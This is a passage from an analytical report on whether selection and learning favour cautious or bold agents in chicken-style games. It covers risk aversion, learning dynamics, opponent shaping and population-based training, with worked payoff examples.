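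Tax inspection can be such a game. A taxpayer wants to cheat only if nobody inspects, and an inspector wants to inspect only if the taxpayer cheats, so any predictable choice by one gives the other a reason to change. If even honest taxpayers find inspections a nuisance, the taxpayer's payoffs have the same order as a driver's in chicken, with cheating in place of going straight. The more taxpayers fear being caught, the fewer inspections it takes to leave them indifferent between cheating and honesty, so fearful taxpayers get inspected less. This game has no other equilibrium, which removes the main objection to the theorem. Chicken has two others, so the simulations are weakest as evidence about chicken.

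Engelmann proved that the pattern in the simulations holds for games with only a mixed equilibrium, provided that all payoffs are equally likely. The most risk-averse players do best in some of these games, while in others moderate risk aversion does better than extreme risk aversion. He grants that such games are only a small share of the situations people face, but he thinks the result might help explain why risk aversion is so common.

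His later paper with Steiner extends the analysis to games that also have equilibria in which neither player randomises. Engelmann and Steiner find that if all the payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, becoming more risk-averse raises a player's payoff in more than three out of four games, although in some of them only for small amounts of risk aversion. The exceptions are games in which a player wants the opponent's move to depend on the player's own move, which is never the case in chicken.

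Caution can also be an advantage in bargaining. The usual result, that caution weakens a bargainer, applies to deals with certain outcomes. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider deals that could leave a player worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse player then needs better terms to accept the risk, and it gets them under Nash's solution.

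For example, suppose a bold and a cautious agent can start a joint project that succeeds with probability 80% and earns 10 for them to share. If it fails, each loses 4. If they don't agree on a split, both get 0. Two bold agents would take 5 each. The cautious agent counts a loss of 4 as a loss of 8, so Nash's formula gives it 5.5 and leaves the bold agent 4.5. After allowing for failures, the cautious agent averages 3.6 and the bold one 2.8.

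In the earlier bargain over chicken, the crash happens if the players fail to agree, so the cautious agent makes concessions to avoid it. The danger in the joint project comes from agreeing to it, so the bold agent has to offer the cautious one better terms to accept. Selection would therefore favour different attitudes to risk in agents that mostly face threats and agents that mostly negotiate risky ventures.

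### When a crash ends the game

So far, the players have kept playing after a crash. If a crash instead bankrupts an agent or causes its developer to delete it, the agent also loses everything it would have earned later.

Suppose that an agent in a standoff expects to earn another 4 afterwards if it survives. Giving way preserves that 4. Standing firm earns a total of 7 if the opponent yields and −4 if there is a crash. If the probability of a crash is p, standing firm averages 7 − 11p, which is better than 4 only if p is below 3/11, or about 27%, the cautious agent's critical risk. The cautious agent counts the crash as a loss of 8, so it chooses the option with the higher average material payoff. The bold agent counts only the immediate loss and stands firm too often. At the 35% chance of a crash considered earlier, standing firm averages 3.15, while giving way earns 4.

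The cautious agent doesn't need to understand any of this. If selection is based on earnings over a lifetime, it can favour an agent with an exaggerated fear of crashes over one that calculates correctly but considers only the current standoff. Higher future earnings would justify more caution. With future earnings of 20, the critical risk falls to about 11%.

When gambles are repeated, the average outcome can be a poor guide to which agents survive. For example, a bet might double the stake with probability 60% and otherwise lose it. If a gambler stakes everything each time, its average wealth grows by 20% per round, to about 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds. But it has only a 0.6% chance of ending with 1,024 times its starting wealth, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. If it instead stakes a fifth of its wealth each time, its wealth grows by about 2% per round in the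 long run and it never goes broke.

Long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of the growth factors, which is the nth root of their product over n rounds, so a single factor of zero makes it zero. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* connects biologists' use of the geometric mean with the Kelly criterion in finance, a rule for making a portfolio grow as fast as possible. The rule is less compelling for investors than for lineages of organisms, because it is best only for investors whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, and others may reasonably want something other than maximum growth. A lineage that grows more slowly than its competitors becomes rarer regardless of anyone's preferences.

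This argument for caution is strongest when the same bad luck hits every agent of a given type. If bold agents each take a separate gamble, some crash and others win, and a large population of them grows at roughly the average rate. Ordinary matches of chicken are separate gambles, since a collision between one pair doesn't harm the next. But even a rare disaster that destroyed all the bold agents together would leave no winners to make up for the losers.

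In *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games*, Ito, Katsumata and colleagues (2017) apply the logarithmic rule to hawk-dove. Their players value a gain or loss by the proportion by which it changes their wealth. When the prize is 4 and an injury costs 3, players in the standard theory should always play hawk. Ito and colleagues find that a player with wealth of 3 or less should instead play dove, however many hawks there are. For very rich players, the best strategy approaches the standard one.

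In the running game, this rule makes an agent with wealth of 100 go straight if the chance that its opponent will go straight is below 32%, close to the bold agent's 33%. The limit falls to 25% with wealth of 10 and 15% with wealth of 5. An agent with 4 or less should never go straight, because a crash would leave it with nothing. An agent may therefore be cautious only because it has little wealth.

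Ito and colleagues study a single choice against opponents whose behaviour is given, and don't work out an equilibrium. Their result shows when a player near ruin should swerve, but an opponent who knew the player was poor could exploit this by going straight, so caution can be wise for the player without being profitable.

### Small populations

Even when two strategies have the same average payoff, the safer one can have an advantage in a small population. Kolodny and Stern (2017) tested this in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* by simulating agents that each made one choice in their lifetime. Cautious agents always received 10, and risk-takers received 5 or 15 with equal probability. Each agent's expected number of offspring was proportional to its payoff, and the population size stayed constant. The simulations started with equal numbers of both types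 and ran until one type had disappeared.

The cautious type won in 53% to 56% of the runs. An example with only two agents shows why. Suppose the cautious agent always gets 10, while the risk-taker is equally likely to get 5 or 15. If the risk-taker gets 5, the total is 15, and each member of the next generation has a 10/15 chance of being the cautious agent's offspring. If the risk-taker gets 15, that chance is 10/25. The average of the two is about 53%. A high payoff for the risk-taker also raises the total, so good luck increases its share of the offspring less than bad luck reduces it.

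Population size, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 agents, made no significant difference. The advantage in each generation is smaller in a larger population, but one type takes longer to displace the other, so the advantage has more generations to accumulate. The advantage faded when agents made many choices in a lifetime, because their good and bad luck tended to cancel out.

Kolodny and Stern note that earlier simulations did find an effect of population size, which they attribute to small differences in the set-up. In those simulations, agents also gambled once in a lifetime, and riskier gambles had larger prizes, so all gambles had the same average payoff. But one offspring in a hundred received a random new strategy. Populations of 50 or 100 evolved a clear preference for safer gambles, while populations of 5,000 or 10,000 showed little or no preference. Selection in the large populations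 was very weak, so it probably could not remove risky strategies as fast as random new ones arrived.

Dividing a large population into small groups restored the preference for safety. With 128 groups of 128 agents, caution still evolved in a total population of more than 16,000, because each agent competed only within its own group. It evolved even with a lot of migration between groups. The preference weakened if agents also had a steady income, since the gamble then mattered less to their success.

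A developer that compares a few dozen agents has a population small enough for such effects, but they are weak. A standard approximation by the geneticist John Gillespie puts the handicap from gambling at the variance in offspring numbers divided by the size of the population. In a population of 100, the gamble between 5 and 15 is equivalent to lowering a risk-taker's average success by about a quarter of 1%. Risk-takers would more than make up for this if they earned even 1% more on average. In chicken, the gap between bold and cautious agents is usually much larger than that, whichever type does better, so population size is likely to matter only when the two types earn nearly the same.

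Chance also matters more than these percentages suggest. Risk-takers won more than 40% of Kolodny and Stern's runs despite being at a disadvantage, and the researchers warn against assuming that any one population will evolve the preference that theory predicts. A developer who runs a selection process once could end up with risk-taking agents even if the process slightly favoured cautious ones.

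### Survival pressure can push either way

The threat of ruin doesn't always produce caution. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that starts with a budget and repeatedly chooses between uncertain options. Gains and losses change the budget, and the agent has to stop when the budget reaches zero. It maximises its total expected reward and has no built-in preference for or against risk.

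This agent must stop if it runs out of money, and it would then lose its future rewards, which encourages caution. But it can't lose more than its budget, so it ignores any loss beyond that, which encourages gambling. Which effect is stronger depends on the budget and on how many rounds remain. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the option with the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget tends to play safe if many rounds remain and to gamble if the end is near.

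One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. It can also give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 20, or an extreme answer, which has a 95% chance of earning 10 and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer earns the most on average, 7. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, it can lose at most 10. The extreme answer then earns 9 on average and the moderate one 8, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. With a small budget and many rounds left, it asks for more detail.

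The same reasoning applies to a standoff in the running game. Suppose a risk-neutral agent has only 1 left and this is its last standoff. It can lose only 1 in a crash, so it stands firm at any risk of disaster below 75%. If it expected to earn another 20 afterwards, it would stand firm only below 12.5%, even though its attitude to risk would be the same.

Whoever deployed the agent may still have to bear the rest of the loss. Increasing the penalty for a crash from 4 to 40 wouldn't deter an agent with 1 left, because it would still lose only 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer has to reward safer outcomes instead, and that this is sure to work only if some available action can't lead to the disaster. Swerving meets this condition in chicken. With a reward of 1 for swerving, the highest crash risk the agent would accept falls from 75% to 50%.

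They also tried a similar problem on five language models. Each model started with $1 and chose between a coin that always paid $1 and one that won or lost $10 with equal probability. With ten rounds to play, all five chose the safe coin first. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) chose the risky coin when the researchers let them think at length. This is the better choice, with an expected final wealth of $6.88 against $6.50. The same three models chose the safe coin when told to think as little as possible, and the two models without reasoning abilities also chose it. The researchers offer this as an illustration and make no statistical claims for it. The underlying theory covers a single agent that knows all the probabilities, so it does not address how two agents close to ruin would behave towards each other.

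## What learning algorithms do in games of chicken

Engelmann and Steiner's theorem, the main argument for caution, applies to players who reach the mixed equilibrium. In Strobel's ever bolder population, players reach an equilibrium with fixed roles, where one goes straight and the other swerves. Many AI agents learn by reinforcement. They try moves, receive rewards and gradually shift towards whatever has brought more reward. In chicken, simple learners of this kind usually end up in fixed roles, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It is less certain that caution decides which learner gets the worse role. Calculations suggest that it often would, but the experiments are few and hard to interpret.

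### Why two learners settle into roles

Suppose A and B play the running game repeatedly, and each adjusts its probability of going straight in whichever direction raises its own average payoff. If B goes straight with probability q, A's average payoff is 2 − 6q higher from going straight than from swerving. A therefore raises its probability of going straight when q is below 1/3 and lowers it when q is above 1/3. B responds to A's probability in the same way.

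If both learners go straight with a probability of exactly 1/3, neither has a reason to change. But suppose chance puts A at 36% and B at 32%, and each then changes its probability by 0.05 times the payoff from going straight minus the payoff from swerving. That difference is 0.08 for A, which rises to 36.4%, and −0.16 for B, which falls to 31.2%. The gap between them grows from 4 percentage points to 5.2, because each learner's change gives the other more reason to move the opposite way. It keeps growing by 30% per step until B always swerves, which happens after 11 steps. After 15 steps, A always goes straight.

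If both learners deviate from the mixed equilibrium by the same amount, they return to it. For example, if both go straight 40% of the time, both cut back, and their distance from 1/3 shrinks by 30% with every step. The mixed equilibrium is stable only while the learners stay identical, and any small difference between them starts the drift. Two populations separate through the same instability when members of each meet only members of the other. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) maps the drift for chicken and likewise finds that the two fixed-role equilibria are stable and the mixed one is unstable.

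In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) trained pairs of agents to play a version of chicken. An agent scored 40 if it went straight and the other swerved, 0 if it swerved and the other went straight, 30 if both swerved, and −30 if they crashed. Each agent started with a roughly even chance of going straight or swerving. When each treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, one learned always to go straight and the other always to swerve, with small differences in their starting parameters determining which did which. Their average score was 20, but each would have scored 30 if both had swerved.

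The same split appears when agents have to work out the game from images. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, placed two agents at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each had to cross to the opposite side. Each agent received a reward for reaching it, a large penalty for colliding, and a small penalty for every moment spent on the way. Both agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. In one layout the agents faced each other, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles.

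Reddi and Vinnicombe expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding a collision, since their positions were symmetric. Instead, one agent learned to travel in a straight line, while the other learned to step aside when they faced each other and to wait when their paths crossed. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight. Both had the same rewards and penalties and neither was risk-averse, so the swerving agent got its role through bad luck in early training. A developer who saw only the trained agents could easily mistake its swerving for risk aversion.

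### How caution tilts a learner towards swerving

Luck matters less when the learners differ in their aversion to a crash. Suppose A is now cautious and counts losses double when it learns. A then estimates the advantage of going straight over swerving as 2 − 10q, while B, the bold agent, still estimates it as 2 − 6p, where p and q are the probabilities that A and B go straight.

If both start by going straight half the time, A faces a difference of −3 and B one of −1. After one step, A goes straight 35% of the time and B 45%. B's probability of going straight stops falling once A's drops below one third, but A's would stop falling only if B's dropped below one fifth, which never happens. After four steps A always swerves, and after nine B always goes straight.

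A cautious agent can still win if it starts out going straight often enough. If B initially goes straight a third of the time, A wins if it starts above about 51%. A cautious agent might start that high if it had trained earlier against opponents that usually gave way. But if both agents start with the same probability, the bold one always wins, and if both starting probabilities are random, the cautious one wins about one time in three. All these figures come from calculations for an idealised learner, not from an experiment.

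After a crash, a cautious agent that relies on a few recent experiences can also be slow to discover that its opponent has started giving way. Suppose each agent estimates the value of going straight, starting at 0, and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. One crash lowers the bold agent's estimate to −2 and the cautious agent's to −4. If the next attempt succeeds and earns 3, their estimates rise to 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. If both value swerving at 0, the bold agent is ready to go straight again, but the cautious one needs a second success. It has fewer chances to get one because it now goes straight only when it experiments.

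Learners can also avoid fixed roles if their choices are random enough. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, train agents towards an equilibrium in which every player is risk-averse and chooses better moves more often, but not always. With enough risk aversion and randomness, the equilibrium is unique. In a symmetric game between identical players, both must use the same strategy in a unique equilibrium, so neither can be the one that always yields.

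Errors alone can have this effect in the running game. Suppose an agent's odds of going straight rise by about 65% for each unit by which going straight seems better to it. Two bold agents then each go straight 43% of the time, crash in 18% of matches and average a payoff of 0.33. If a cautious agent replaces one of them, it goes straight 8% of the time and the remaining bold agent 68%. The cautious agent then averages 0.15 and the bold one 1.93, so caution is a disadvantage here even without fixed roles. The extra swerving that Engelmann and Steiner's theorem relies on doesn't occur, because a noisy learner doesn't have to be indifferent between its moves.

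### A theory of risk-sensitive learning

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies large populations whose members reconsider their moves one at a time. As in Young's model of bargaining customs, agents usually pick the best reply but sometimes make mistakes, and those mistakes determine the long-run outcome.

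Each agent judges a gamble with payoff R by the entropic risk measure, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E stands for the average. When β is close to zero, this is roughly the average payoff plus β/2 times the variance, so an agent is risk-averse if β is negative and risk-seeking if β is positive. An even chance of 3 or −4 is worth −0.5 to a risk-neutral agent but about −1.64 to one with β = −0.2.

The theorems are about coordination games, in which each player wants to match the other's move. A standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag has a higher payoff but is risky if the other hunter might not join in. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when all agents in a single population share the same attitude to risk, sufficiently risk-seeking agents settle on the equilibrium with the higher payoff. Sufficiently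 risk-averse agents settle on the maximin equilibrium, in which each agent plays the move with the best worst case.

In one stag hunt example, hunting the stag together pays each player 4 and playing safe together pays each 3. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0, and one that plays safe against a stag hunter gets 2. Risk-neutral agents end up playing safe. According to the formula for the version in which all mistakes are equally likely, agents start to prefer the stag only when β exceeds about 0.28. Risk-seeking is good for everyone in this game because agents gamble that the other player will cooperate, whereas in chicken they gamble that the other player will give way.

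The theorems don't cover a single population playing chicken, because each player wants to do the opposite of its opponent. Two separate populations can fit the definition if we swap the names of one side's moves, so that "straight" for one side counts as matching "swerve" for the other. Mohammadi and colleagues don't take this step, but once it is taken, their result for two populations applies to the running game. That result is based on comparing how many mistakes would overturn each equilibrium.

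Suppose there are 100 risk-neutral agents on one side and 100 agents with a β of −0.2 on the other. The risk-averse agents swerve once more than 18% of their opponents go straight, and the risk-neutral ones once more than 33% do. If the risk-averse side is going straight, it therefore takes only 19 opponents going straight by mistake to make it swerve, compared with 34 for the risk-neutral side. As a result, in the long run the risk-neutral side goes straight and the risk-averse side swerves. By the same calculation, a side with a β of 0.2 would make the risk-neutral side swerve, so being risk-seeking brings a further advantage.

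A simulation in the paper supports the same conclusion, although the game isn't chicken. Two populations of 100 prefer different equilibria, and one population has a safe move with a guaranteed payoff of 4. Mohammadi and colleagues varied this population's attitude to risk while holding the other's fixed, and ran each combination 250 times. When this population was more risk-seeking, more runs ended in the equilibrium it preferred. Greater risk aversion led it to choose the safe move more often, which gave the other population its preferred outcome.

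This supports the view that boldness wins when two groups meet only each other. But attitudes to risk stay fixed, as in Young's model, so the theory doesn't show that selection would remove the side that gives way.

### Loss-averse learners against risk-neutral ones

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) tests pairs of learning algorithms with different attitudes to risk in several games, including chicken. In its version of chicken, a player scores 1 for winning, 0 if both swerve, −1 for giving way and −10 for a crash. A risk-neutral learner represents an AI agent, and a loss-averse one represents a human. The loss-averse learner follows prospect theory, a model of human choice developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It judges outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains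 and distorts probabilities.

Each pair played 50,000 rounds. The researchers tried three reference points: the learner's own recent payoffs, its opponent's recent payoffs, and the payoff it had learned to expect. In one set of trials the learners had no memory of previous rounds, and in another they could base their moves on the last two.

Without memory, most pairs settled into fixed roles, though a few kept mixing their moves. The loss-averse learner did better than the risk-neutral one when its reference point was based on its opponent's payoffs or its own expectations, but not with the third reference point. With memory, the learners mixed much more, and with two of the three reference points both sides averaged about 0. Waldner and colleagues conclude that the risk-neutral learner had no clear advantage.

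This result may not contradict the calculations that favour bold learners, because the loss-averse learner in this experiment may not have been cautious in the relevant sense. Giving way has a payoff of −1 in this version of chicken, so loss aversion adds weight to giving way as well as to the crash. Against an opponent that is already holding course, the risk-neutral learner's critical risk is 2/11, or about 18%. The loss-averse learner's is also about 18%, given a reference point of 0 and undistorted probabilities. If its reference point is instead the 1 that its opponent keeps winning, its critical risk rises to about 22%, so it should be slightly harder to coerce. In the running game, giving way has a payoff of 0, so only the crash counts as a loss.

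The loss-averse learner also tracked how often its opponent made each move, which the risk-neutral learner didn't do. In the trials without memory, prospect theory changed at most about 1% of the loss-averse learner's choices in chicken. A few such changes early on might decide the roles, but the learner's better results could equally come from tracking its opponent's moves. A cleaner test would compare two learners that were identical except that one doubled the penalty for a crash.

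Waldner and colleagues also tested agents that knew the payoffs and didn't learn. These agents were also loss-averse, but when two of them met, they crashed in every round. Such an agent works out its opponent's best reply to each of its own moves, then picks the move that leads to the better result. If it goes straight, the best reply is to swerve, so it expects to win 1. If it swerves, the best reply is to go straight, so it expects to lose 1. It therefore goes straight, and so does an opponent that uses the same method. Neither accounts for both going straight, so their aversion to losing 10 never affects the decision. Always going straight did work well against learners, which could adapt.

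In the stag hunt, the results didn't follow the pattern that Mohammadi and colleagues predict for risk-averse populations. Each player got 3 if both hunted the stag and 1 if both hunted hares. If only one hunted the stag, that player got 0 and the other got 2. With these payoffs, the theory favours neither equilibrium in a risk-neutral population, so any risk aversion should favour the hare. In the trials without memory, two risk-neutral learners ended up hunting hares. But two loss-averse learners hunted the stag with two of the three reference points, and so did mixed pairs.

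Loss aversion is again a doubtful explanation, since it changed fewer than one choice in 200. Two learners in a single match also differ greatly from the large populations in the theory. Still, the comparison shows that a result about "risk-averse learners" can depend heavily on the details of the algorithm.

### When every learner is cautious

In other work, all the agents are risk-averse, so it doesn't show how a cautious agent would do against a bold one. Gonzales and colleagues report that, on standard coordination tasks, their risk-averse agents were competitive with agents trained towards a Nash equilibrium when each played with partners from its own training. With unfamiliar partners, the risk-averse agents were much more robust.

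An earlier example is the risk-averse equilibrium that Slumbers and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which each player seeks the least variable payoff for a given average. It cut crashes sevenfold in a driving task, but it assumes that every player is averse to risk, so it doesn't show what happens when only one driver is. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests that DeepMind released in 2021, is closer to the situation of rival developers because it places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. It includes scenarios based on chicken, but they don't compare different levels of risk aversion.

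### Learners that try to make the other yield

The learners described so far treat their opponents as part of the environment. An opponent-shaping learner accounts for its opponent's learning, and chooses its own updates partly for their effect on what the opponent will learn. The best-known method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018. Before each update, a LOLA learner predicts its opponent's next update and works out how its own update would alter the opponent's.

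In chicken, shaping gives the learner an extra reason to go straight. In the running game, the more often A goes straight, the more B's next update moves towards swerving, and A gains when B swerves, whichever move A makes. Suppose A expects B to change its probability of going straight by η times the difference between B's payoffs from going straight and from swerving, where η is A's look-ahead rate. Shaping then adds 6η(1 + 6p) to A's incentive to go straight, which is never negative.

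If B is an ordinary learner, A can use this to push B into swerving. But suppose both agents are shapers with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, and both currently go straight every time. An ordinary learner's incentive to go straight would be −4, so it would swerve more often. A, however, expects B's next update to cut B's probability of going straight from 100% to 60%, which improves A's incentive to −1.6, and shaping adds another 4.2. The total is 2.6, so A keeps going straight, expecting B to yield. B does the same, and they crash in every round.

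Hutter found both effects in experiments with LOLA and a modified version called Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), using different look-ahead rates. The table shows the average payoff of LOLA learners after 1,000 updates, across 100 experiments per pairing. The payoff is 40 for a win and 30 for a draw.

| Learner's look-ahead rate | Against 1 | Against 3 | Against 10 | Against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
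| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 did best overall, and looking much further ahead was a serious handicap. Yet two learners with a rate of 3 averaged only 21.2 against each other, compared with the 30 they would have earned by both swerving. With SOS, a learner with a rate of 3 also beat one with a rate of 1, which averaged 0. The winner had learned to stop responding to predictions of its opponent's behaviour and go straight regardless. This is the same kind of commitment as throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and the learner arrived at it without any taste for risk.

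When both learners shape each other, the outcome depends on the method. With the exact form of LOLA, both swerving became the most likely result at some intermediate look-ahead rates. Two learners using exact SOS still fell into fixed roles. LOLA and SOS were first published with a simpler approximation of the update, and with that approximation both learners ended up going straight when the look-ahead rate was high enough. This happened even with SOS, which was designed to stop learners from overestimating how much their opponents would yield.

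Hutter also compared the two methods in another game where each player gains by pushing its own number higher, but both lose if the total gets too high. Two SOS learners earned more than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner. Each developer would therefore choose LOLA, and both would earn less than if they had both chosen SOS. LOLA, the more aggressive method, spreads here even though all the agents are risk-neutral.

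These failures occur partly because a LOLA learner predicts its opponent's update as if the opponent were an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the opponent is also trying to shape the other player's learning. To correct this, Willi and colleagues proposed COLA in 2022, a method that searches for update rules that remain consistent when both learners use them.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extends shaping to language models. One model updates after every 20-round game, while the other updates only after several of its opponent's updates, so that it can learn how to influence them. Repeated chicken appears to be one of the three games that test whether the second model can exploit the first.

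Caution could make the contest between shapers more dangerous. A cautious agent reacts more strongly to the threat of a crash, so a shaper expects it to back down faster. Suppose that two shapers know each other's attitudes, have a look-ahead rate of 0.05 and are both going straight. If both are bold, each has an incentive of −0.7 to keep going straight, so it starts to back off. If both are cautious, the incentive is +1.5, even though each feels the crash as a loss of 8, because each expects the other to swerve out of fear. These figures are calculated for the running game, not measured in an experiment, but they suggest that two cautious agents may still crash if each relies on the other's caution.

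## Whether population-based training rewards gambling

Developers can also train many agents side by side, copy the successful ones and discard the rest. An attitude to risk can then spread even if no agent changes its own. In most of the evolutionary models above, a type spread according to its average payoff. Developers more often rank their agents and copy the ones at the top. A gambler is more likely than a steady agent to finish first, and also more likely to finish last, so copying by rank can make gambling more or less common even when it doesn't change the average payoff.

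### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) to tune settings, such as the speed of learning, that developers usually fix before training starts. In their video-game experiments, they trained between 10 and 80 agents at once, each with its own settings. Every few million steps, the procedure ranked an agent by its rewards in its last ten episodes. If the agent was in the bottom 20%, the procedure replaced its neural network and settings with those of a random member of the top 20%. It then changed the copied settings slightly, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

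Later systems use the same basic method. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the worst fifth of the population copies the best fifth after every ten updates. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) applies the method to whole simulated worlds, replacing the lowest-scoring worlds with higher-scoring ones.

Some of the benefit of population-based training comes from luck. Jaderberg and colleagues note that when one agent happens to explore well, its discoveries soon reach the whole population. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect by giving 32 agents identical settings, so that they differed only by chance. On two of their simulated-robot tasks, copying the best agents still beat training all 32 separately. Copying a lucky explorer helps because the copy inherits what that agent learned, but a copy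 of an agent that won a gamble has to take the gamble again at the same odds.

An agent's attitude to risk could itself be one of the settings. If its weight on losses starts at 2, as in the cautious agent, three cuts of 20% bring it to about 1, the bold agent's weight. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) selected on something similar in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each agent had its own values for various events in the game, and selection adjusted these values towards whatever helped its team win.

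### Thirty agents with one match each

Suppose a developer has fifteen bold agents that always go straight and fifteen cautious ones that always swerve. Each plays one match of the report's example game against an opponent from a fixed pool that goes straight a third of the time. A bold agent scores 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. A cautious agent scores 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. Both types average 0.67, so copying agents in proportion to average payoff would favour neither. In a typical ranking, ten bold agents come first with 3, followed by ten cautious agents with 1, five cautious agents with 0 and five bold agents with −4.

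| Score | Agents |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 bold |
| 1 | 10 cautious |
| 0 | 5 cautious |
| −4 | 5 bold |

If the developer copies the top six over the bottom six, all six copies are bold, but so are five of the six agents they replace. The number of bold agents therefore rises from 15 to 16 (16.3 when averaged over every possible set of results). If the developer repeats the process against the same pool, the number keeps rising, but more slowly, because crashed bold agents increasingly fill the bottom six. Once 24 of the 30 are bold, the average gain is only about 0.2 agents per round. Cautious agents hardly ever reach the top six, so their number has almost no way to recover.

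Copying only the best agent over all the others makes all thirty bold in one round, unless all fifteen bold agents crash, which happens about one time in 14 million.

The opposite happens if the developer discards the bottom six agents and replaces them with copies of randomly chosen survivors rather than the top scorers. Typically, five bold agents and one cautious one are discarded, leaving 10 bold agents among the 24 survivors. The six copies then include 2.5 bold agents on average, so the number of bold agents falls from 15 to 12.5. All three cases have the same agents, game and scores, and differ only in the copying rule.

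In small populations, copying agents in proportion to their payoffs slightly disadvantages gamblers. By Gillespie's approximation, which *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) also uses, a one-in-ten chance of 10 and otherwise nothing has an effective payoff of 0.7 in a population of 30, compared with 1 for a sure payoff of 1. But if fifteen agents take this gamble, fifteen take the sure 1 and the developer copies only the best agent, that agent is a gambler 79% of the time.

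### Dekel and Scotchmer's winner-take-all contests

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, examined the conjecture that such contests breed risk-takers and found it only partly true. In their main model, each member of an infinite population inherits a preference for one of several lotteries. The members form random groups of m, and each draws a result from its preferred lottery. The member with the highest result in each group leaves m offspring that share its preference, and the others leave none. A lottery takes over if, in every possible mix of players, those who prefer it win more often than their share of the group would predict.

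Two of their examples show this in groups of two. In each, players who take a sure 1 compete with players whose gamble also averages 1.

| Gamble | Chance of beating a sure 1 |
|---|---|
| **Frequent win:** 1.5 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0 | 2/3 |
| **Long shot:** 2.5 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0.25 | 1/3 |

A player with only one rival needs to come out ahead more often than not, and the size of the win doesn't matter. A riskier lottery therefore has no general advantage. The frequent win drives out the sure 1, which drives out the long shot, but the long shot beats the frequent win five times in nine, so the three lotteries form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. The population is in equilibrium when each of the two gambles has a 3/7 share and the sure 1 has 1/7, but Dekel and Scotchmer did not check whether this equilibrium is stable.

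*Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) also finds that the shape of the gamble matters, using a different model of a single newcomer's chance of taking over a finite population. When payoffs are skewed one way, a newcomer with a lower average and more variable payoffs can have a better chance than one with a higher average and steadier payoffs. When they are skewed the other way, steadier payoffs help, and with even odds only a higher average helps.

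The long shot loses to the sure 1 in pairs but takes over in groups of five or more, because the winner has to beat everyone else in the group. A single long-shot player in a group of five wins a third of the time, well above its fair share of one fifth. A single safe player among four long-shot players wins only if all four miss, which happens 19.8% of the time, just under its fair share.

Dekel and Scotchmer say that one lottery "tail-dominates" another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. They prove that in large enough groups, a lottery that tail-dominates all the others takes over. When two lotteries have the same average and one is a riskier version of the other, the riskier one tail-dominates and so takes over.

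Tail dominance depends only on the top payoffs, not on the average. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of −100 tail-dominates a sure 9, although it averages −98.9. This gamble takes over in groups of 650 or more, by the same kind of calculation as for the long shot.

Dekel and Scotchmer find that the effect is weaker when the whole population competes at once and the winner produces the entire next generation than when many small groups compete separately. In their example, one lottery gives 1 or 2 with equal probability and the other gives 0 or 2. The first lottery is plainly better, and it takes over when the groups are small because it wins more of the groups in which nobody draws a 2. In a large population, somebody almost certainly draws a 2, so a random tie-break decides the winner and the difference between 1 and 0 hardly ever matters. If occasional mutations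 restore the losing type, the population alternates between the two lotteries and spends about half its time on each.

Dekel and Scotchmer set a stricter condition for a lottery to prevail in a whole-population contest. It must have some chance of a result that the other lottery can never produce. A large population with rare mutations then chooses that lottery nearly all the time. Going straight meets this condition in the running game because it can earn 3, while swerving never earns more than 1. That is why copying the single best of the thirty agents makes them all bold.

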